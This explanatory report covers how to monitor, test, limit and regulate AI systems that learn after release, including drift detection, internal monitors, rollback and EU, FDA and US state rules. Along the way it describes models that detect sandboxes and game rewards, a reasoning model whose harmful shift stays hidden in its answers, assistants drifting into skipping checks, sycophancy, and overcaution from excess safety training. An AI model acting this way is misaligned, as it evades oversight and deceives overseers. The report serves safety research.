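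The system may also notice that it is in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell and then try tricks to get a better reward. Sandbox tests might therefore show little about how a system behaves in real use.

### Detecting small changes

If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after an update, the rise may be due to chance, because even an unchanged model gives different answers from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) addresses this by checking its method on known cases. It first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. It then tests copies of the model fine-tuned on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples.

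With a few hundred questions, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in two small open models. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it. Adding questions improved precision more than using a better AI judge would have, because most of the random variation came from the model being tested.

With reasoning on, the shift could go undetected in Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning model in the experiment. When it reasoned before answering, a copy trained on data that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same copy's answers were clearly worse. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Evaluators should test models in those cheaper settings as well as the default one, because a model could pass in the default setting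 and misbehave in a cheaper one.

### Forecasting where a copy is heading

A predictive monitor would estimate a copy's future profile from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. Sandboxes could supply the training data. Each example would contain a state, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators then measured. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want monitors to give reliable probabilities and to warn when a trajectory becomes hard to predict.

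Even an imperfect monitor could make testing far more efficient. Suppose 1,000 of a million copies are bad, and a monitor flags 10,000 copies that include 800 of the bad ones. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three bad copies if drawn from the full million, and about 240 if drawn from the flagged copies.

Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working example of a monitor, by Bigelow and colleagues, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. They cite no equivalent for stored memory or changing weights, so monitors for those appear to be only a proposal.

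Barez suggests monitoring a model's internal mechanisms. He compares ordinary evaluation to a driving test for a car that later rebuilds itself, and monitoring to checking that the brakes are still connected. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features responsible for refusals, they could check those features after every update. He hopes this would take fewer resources than testing behaviour and detect problems earlier, but says the tools don't exist yet.

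Experiments with fine-tuning give this idea some support. Kaplan describes an internal monitor by Nghiem and colleagues that distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. It detected the drift at about the same point as behavioural tests, so it gave no early warning. But when Kaplan used it on the reasoning model, it detected the shift that had not shown in the model's answers. Such a monitor needs access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of closed models usually lack.

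### Why forecasts might fail

Forecasting works best when small differences between copies of a system stay small. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, they grow exponentially. Suppose two copies differ by one part in a thousand and the difference doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions it has grown about a thousandfold, and one copy no longer predicts the other. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 100 sessions.

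A system might also settle into one of several stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. For example, one assistant might store a few notes about asking for confirmation, become more cautious, and so store more such notes. Another might become steadily hastier. If every simulated clerk in the sandbox is careful, the evaluators may never find the hasty pattern, while an attacker could look for inputs that lead to it.

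Feedback from users can make either problem better or worse. A clerk who corrects an assistant's mistakes may pull it back towards good behaviour, while one who approves everything reinforces whatever it already does. Evaluators need only one bad run to establish that a bad pattern exists, but they can't rule one out even after a thousand good runs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible for all forms of continual learning, but how common they are in practice is an open question. Some critics may think that no general learning system can avoid them. The researchers reply that only experiments can settle this, which is reasonable but means their approach might fail.

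One suggestion is that developers choose learning methods that are easier to predict. With a contractive update rule, differences between copies shrink when the copies receive the same inputs. If the difference halves every session, it falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten sessions. This makes forecasts easy, but the effect of any old lesson fades just as fast, and continual learning is mainly meant to retain old lessons.

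### Existing safeguards and regular retesting

Another view is that existing safeguards, such as filters that block harmful outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning, are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that a system may develop new behaviours that filters miss or catch too late. Developers also calibrate these safeguards on the released version, so a monitor might raise false alarms about tasks the system has since learned to do properly. The objection is weaker for simple filters, because a filter that recognises instructions for making a nerve agent can block them however the system learned to write them. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept filters as one layer of protection among several.

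Evaluators could also retest the system after each update. This is practical for narrow systems with a defined task, and researchers have proposed it for medical devices that keep learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for a general system that learns separately for each user. Retesting is much easier when all users share the same weights.

Cursor already updates its specialised coding model, Composer, this way. It retrains the model on live use and can produce a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor collects users' interactions, turns them into rewards (based, for instance, on whether someone kept an edit), updates the weights, tests the new checkpoint for regressions and then releases it. This produces at most about 1,750 checkpoints a year. Testing them all at the $5 per test assumed earlier would cost less than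 $9,000, although realistic programming tests cost far more than short questions.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning while in use, and recommends testing them during use as well. It cites the taxi company Lyft, which alternated between policies in its live service to measure their effects.

Retesting can still miss slow changes if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a test cannot detect drops smaller than two percentage points, and ten updates each cause a drop of one point. Every update passes, but the system ends up ten points worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, avoids this by comparing each update with the starting checkpoint. It also counts the driving situations in which performance got worse, since an average score can hide them.

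Outsiders can retest a commercial model too, but they may not know when it has changed. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

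## Controls and laws for systems that learn after release

When a system changes after release, somebody has to limit, check or undo the change. Developers of models that don't change after release can do most of their safety work beforehand, and the value of that work depends partly on the order in which they do it.

### How safety training loses its last place

A developer chooses the pretraining data and may remove dangerous material from it. The developer then trains the model in skills, gives it safety training and runs the final tests. These stages overlap somewhat, but safety training comes late enough to correct behaviour the model learned earlier, and little or no training follows that could weaken it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage.

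If the system keeps learning after release, its daily work becomes the last stage of its training, and nobody has selected that material for safety. Learning from it can weaken the earlier safety training, as training on school mathematics did with Llama 2.

Developers can use automated tools such as Petri to test a frozen model in thousands of scenarios for misbehaviour, but a system with months of memories is also harder to examine this way. The essay cites Alex Mallen's argument that evaluators might invent a memory store of the right size but would struggle to reproduce the causal chains in a real one. For example, an assistant might make a mistake in March, receive a complaint, write a note afterwards, and later skip a check because of that note.

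Filtering the pretraining data also becomes less useful. A developer can leave out papers that would help someone make a biological weapon. According to the essay, O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that such filtering is currently the strongest defence against people who fine-tune a model to do harm. A frozen model may still find these papers with a search tool, but it can only combine what fits in its context window, whereas a learning system could absorb the subject over several months. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Wilf-Townsend (2025) says this could even happen by accident in a pharmaceutical company or university lab.

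The developer could also filter what the system learns from after release, although harmful examples are harder to recognise when they arrive one at a time. If the system stores its lessons as text, a filter can check those lessons as well as the material they came from.

### Limits on how far a system can move

One response is to stop a system from moving too far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested. This requires a measure of distance. The size of the change in the weights is a poor one, as the two-weight network showed. Developers can instead compare behaviour, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

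distance = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over every possible action a

Here q(a) is the probability that the tested checkpoint takes action a, and p(a) is the probability after learning. The distance is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose the office assistant has changed in one of these ways:

| Behaviour | Tested checkpoint | After learning | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before making a payment | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |
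| Asks before making a payment | 99% | 90% | 0.14 |
| Books a €900 laptop as an asset | 70% | 3% | 1.04 |

A limit of 0.1 on every behaviour would block the laptop lesson, which the firm wants, but would let the assistant skip confirmation five times as often as before. A low limit therefore makes more sense for behaviours that nobody wants to change, such as asking before a payment, but developers of a general system can't list them all.

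This takes only a modest amount of computing, since the developer just has to run both versions on the same questions. The larger drawback is that a strict limit prevents some useful learning. Developers already use penalties of this kind during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to an earlier version, but firm limits on learning after release are still mostly a proposal.

According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, companies will probably prefer systems with such limits for most office work, but competition from much more capable open-source systems could change this. A company that keeps a system without them for its own research could sell regular snapshots of it, testing each as it would test a frozen model. The riskier system would still operate inside the company, where outsiders know least about it.

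### Checking and undoing updates

A developer can also train each update on a copy of the model and install it only if it passes a set of tests. This is already practical for models that all users share, such as Cursor's Composer. Wilf-Townsend reports that Cursor updates another model, Tab, several times a day.

When copies of a system learn separately, even a good check lets many bad updates through in total. Suppose each copy updates nightly, one update in 50 is harmful, and the check catches 90% of the harmful ones. Each copy would then install about 0.7 harmful updates a year, or about 730 across 1,000 firms with one copy each. If the check also wrongly rejects 5% of good updates, each firm loses about 18 nights of useful lessons a year. A stricter check would catch more bad updates but would probably reject more good ones.

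If an assistant stores its lessons as notes, a person can check them before the assistant uses them. Users of some products can already read and edit such notes. Checking takes time and won't catch every harmful note.

When a bad update gets through, the developer can restore an earlier version. Companies already do this with shared models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. For a learning system, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest circuit breakers, which would pause or reverse learning when a monitor finds that the system has become unpredictable.

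Storing a nightly snapshot of a model with 27 billion weights would take about 20 terabytes a year, or about 8 GB if only a 22 MB adapter changes. But restoring a version from 30 nights ago also removes the useful things the model has learned since then, unless a firm has kept the data and can retrain without the bad part. Restoring an old version also doesn't recover payments the model has already made. The firm still needs people who can do the work while the system is unavailable. Hospitals may find this difficult because staff can lose skills when they rely on AI, according to *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025).

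Keeping each customer's learning separate limits how far a mistake spreads. If one firm's clerk teaches the assistant to skip checks, no other firm is affected. Products with personal memory already work this way, and so do the adapters that customers train themselves, but automatic weight updates for each user are still a research idea. But separation leaves more copies to test and keeps useful lessons from spreading. It also doesn't stop a dishonest supplier who sends the same misleading invoice to a thousand firms.

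### Renewing safety training

A developer could make safety training the most recent training again by repeating a little of it after every round of learning, like the daily character training that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests. This can help even if each session repairs only part of the damage. For example, if each day's work lowers a safety score by two points and each daily session then recovers half of the total loss so far, after many days the score settles two points below its starting value. If each session recovers only a tenth of the loss, the score settles 18 points below. Without these sessions, it would fall by 60 points in 30 days.

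This calculation assumes that the safety examples cover whatever safe behaviour the system has lost. If they are all about dangerous chemistry, they may do nothing for an assistant that has stopped reporting its own errors. Adding 250 safety examples to 5,000 work examples would increase the training data by only 5%, but too much safety training could make the system overcautious, as replay did with Llama 2. Small experiments support the idea, but nobody has published a test of it over months of real use.

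### Monitoring by capability

Monitoring is usually done task by task, which is difficult when a general system does hundreds of tasks. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tasks by the ability they depend on. They wrote about language models in hospitals, not about continual learning, but the method could also detect some changes in a system that keeps learning.

In their example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from appointments and write instructions for patients going home. All three tasks require summarising. Occasionally a document leaves out important information, but there are too few cases in any one task to reveal a pattern. When staff combine the reports of these errors, they find that the errors occur when the input is too long. They can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

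A hypothetical example shows why grouping tasks helps. Suppose staff check 400 documents a month for each of three tasks and normally find four per task with missing information. One month they find eight for each task. For any one task, a result at least this bad would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so they might ignore it. Across all three tasks, they have found 24 errors instead of the expected 12, and a total at least that high would happen by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

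Kellogg and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by having other AI models do frequent checks and people review what those models flag. The checking models also need testing, and many abilities have no reliable automatic measure yet. Very risky tasks would probably still need their own monitoring and human supervision.

The method remains a proposal, and it would be less effective if copies of a system learned separately. If 1,000 firms have copies that changed in different ways, adding up their errors could hide a serious problem in one copy. Grouping errors within a single firm would still work, but with less data.

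### EU rules for high-risk systems

Lawmakers wrote most AI rules for products that stay the same between releases, but the EU's AI Act mentions systems that learn after release. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Using an office assistant to book invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. But if a firm turns its assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, the assistant becomes high-risk and the firm takes on the provider's legal duties, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains. CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

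Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the assistant ranks applicants from a certain college too low. The firm doesn't interview them, so the assistant never receives evidence that they would have been good employees. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take measures against any loops that remain. The firm could, for instance, interview a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants.

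Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider also has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE explains that, under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

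Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

A provider might declare, for instance, that nightly training can change how the assistant ranks applicants as long as the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. An update that widened the gap to four points would fall outside the plan. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly they describe future changes, so they have an incentive to foresee as much as possible. But if a plan allows almost any change, the original assessment provides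 little information about the later system.

Routine retraining can be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a company periodically retrains its hiring system on the last 12 months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear when such a shift becomes substantial. CERRE recommends official criteria and lists of examples, as regulators already provide for medical software.

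A planned update can also cause problems in another system. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to decide when to warn nurses afterwards. The rating system's provider retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the warning system may get worse even though nobody has changed it. A new assessment of the rating system alone might not reveal this.

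The Act therefore also relies on monitoring after release. Under Recital 155, all providers of high-risk systems should have a monitoring system, partly so that they can deal more quickly with risks from continued learning.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

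### EU rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models underneath such systems. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission explains how it interprets the rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding.

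According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, any later development of a model by its original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider therefore can't avoid its duties by calling the model finished. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider has to keep its documentation up to date throughout that lifecycle. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

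Other companies that modify a model usually don't take on a provider's duties. The Commission's main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company only has to document its changes and the new training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this threshold as a presumption and says that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case.

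A firm that fine-tunes its own assistant would almost never reach the threshold. Suppose the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the firm adds a million tokens a night. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the firm would need about 13,700 years to add a third of the original training compute.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because training on a few thousand examples can seriously weaken a model's safeguards or change its behaviour in unrelated subjects. But computing power is easy to measure, and the high computing threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork.

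### Medical devices and US state laws

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed method for approving future changes. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

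One early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the manufacturer used such a plan for future changes. The approach suits a device with a narrow purpose, because cardiologists can judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis, and a new version can be tested in the same way as the old one.

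The EU's exception for planned changes follows a similar idea, but FDA guidance covers the plan in more detail. The guidance allows automatic updates and changes specific to one hospital, provided the manufacturer specifies and can test them. A plan for a general assistant would be much harder to write, because its next task might be a tax return or a redundancy letter.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on catastrophic risks from the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

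The law doesn't define "substantially modified" and requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is big enough to need a new report. This is flexible, but it lets a developer choose a threshold that its daily updates will never reach.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and both require a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither law requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model or an update.

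### An assistant that updates every night

Suppose nightly training on the day's corrections updates the office assistant's weights. The legal effect depends on who runs the training and what the firm uses the assistant for.

| Rules | Situation | What a nightly update requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose rules | The developer trains the model | Up-to-date documentation, since it remains the same model |
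| EU general-purpose rules | The firm trains its own copy | Usually nothing, because the firm uses too little computing power |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | The assistant ranks job applicants | A new assessment if a substantial change falls outside the provider's plan |
| FDA | The assistant is part of a medical device | Tests and limits from the authorised plan |
| California and, from January 2027, New York | The developer updates a very large model | A public report if the modification is substantial |

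If the assistant does ordinary bookkeeping, none of these rules requires anyone to test it every morning. If it ranks applicants, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning for the nightly learning, but must keep monitoring the results. If it helps diagnose patients, the plan might require every new version to pass a fixed test before use.

The state laws fit nightly updates least well. If every update counted as substantial, a developer would publish 365 reports a year that hardly anyone would read. But the model could change a great deal in a year without a new report if no update counted. Under a better rule, developers would compare each version with the last one they reported on and publish a new report once the total change passed a limit. Large developers could already write such a limit into their frameworks.

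Responsibility is also harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. Another company adapts the developer's model for insurance, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through everyday use. The agent may not have been able to detect the change, and the developer, which understands the model better, did not control what it learned. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of them should be liable. There is a good argument for holding the developer at least partly responsible if it could have prevented this kind of learning but sold the model without any limits.

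### Whether to regulate models or something else

Many current rules apply to models based on the computing power used in their original training. Wilf-Townsend argues that this criterion will be less reliable if models gain abilities during use, and that there could eventually be at least as many different models as users.

Some experts want to regulate AI companies as a whole instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning would weaken this approach too, because a model could change in important ways after the company finishes its work. Regulators might monitor individual copies, but that could mean examining people's private work. They could also regulate how developers allow their models to change. Such rules seem more practical when the developer hosts every copy and can set limits for all of them at once, but they would be hard to enforce when people run models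 on their own computers.

*Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly that the same model can do more with extra computing time, better tools or access to restricted data. Companies and regulators often assume instead that a model's abilities depend mainly on its training. Continual learning may become another source of such gains.

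Goemans and colleagues recommend other kinds of oversight in addition to model tests. For example, rules could require a company that builds a much more capable system on someone else's model to run its own tests of that system. Rules could also cover a developer's internal procedures, or how much authority an AI agent has. They suggest monitoring after release as a possible answer to continual learning, but say much depends on how it works in practice.

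Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the original model still limits what later improvements can achieve. This is a good reason to keep testing that model, and a nightly update that teaches an assistant a firm's laptop rule won't make a weak model dangerous. But safeguards can weaken even if abilities don't grow, so testing only the original model isn't enough. Another objection is that alternatives to the current approach are premature and could produce a costly patchwork of rules. Goemans and colleagues accept that some alternatives may prove impractical, but think it is better to prepare them before the current approach fails.

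Strict rules could also delay useful corrections. Suppose an assistant makes 20 wrong payments a day, and the developer has a fix that would take 30 days to assess fully. Waiting for the assessment would allow another 600 wrong payments. Installing the fix immediately might introduce a new fault that causes 10,000 wrong payments before anyone notices. If the chance of this is 1%, the expected harm is 100 wrong payments and waiting is worse, but at 10% the expected harm is 1,000 and waiting is better.

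This is a good argument for checking small corrections quickly, but it doesn't justify leaving updates unchecked. EU product guidance follows a similar principle. CERRE explains that regulators can treat software repairs as maintenance if the repairs don't affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests of parts that the change didn't affect. In a neural network, though, it is hard to know which parts are unaffected, since a correction about invoices can also change how the assistant handles payments.
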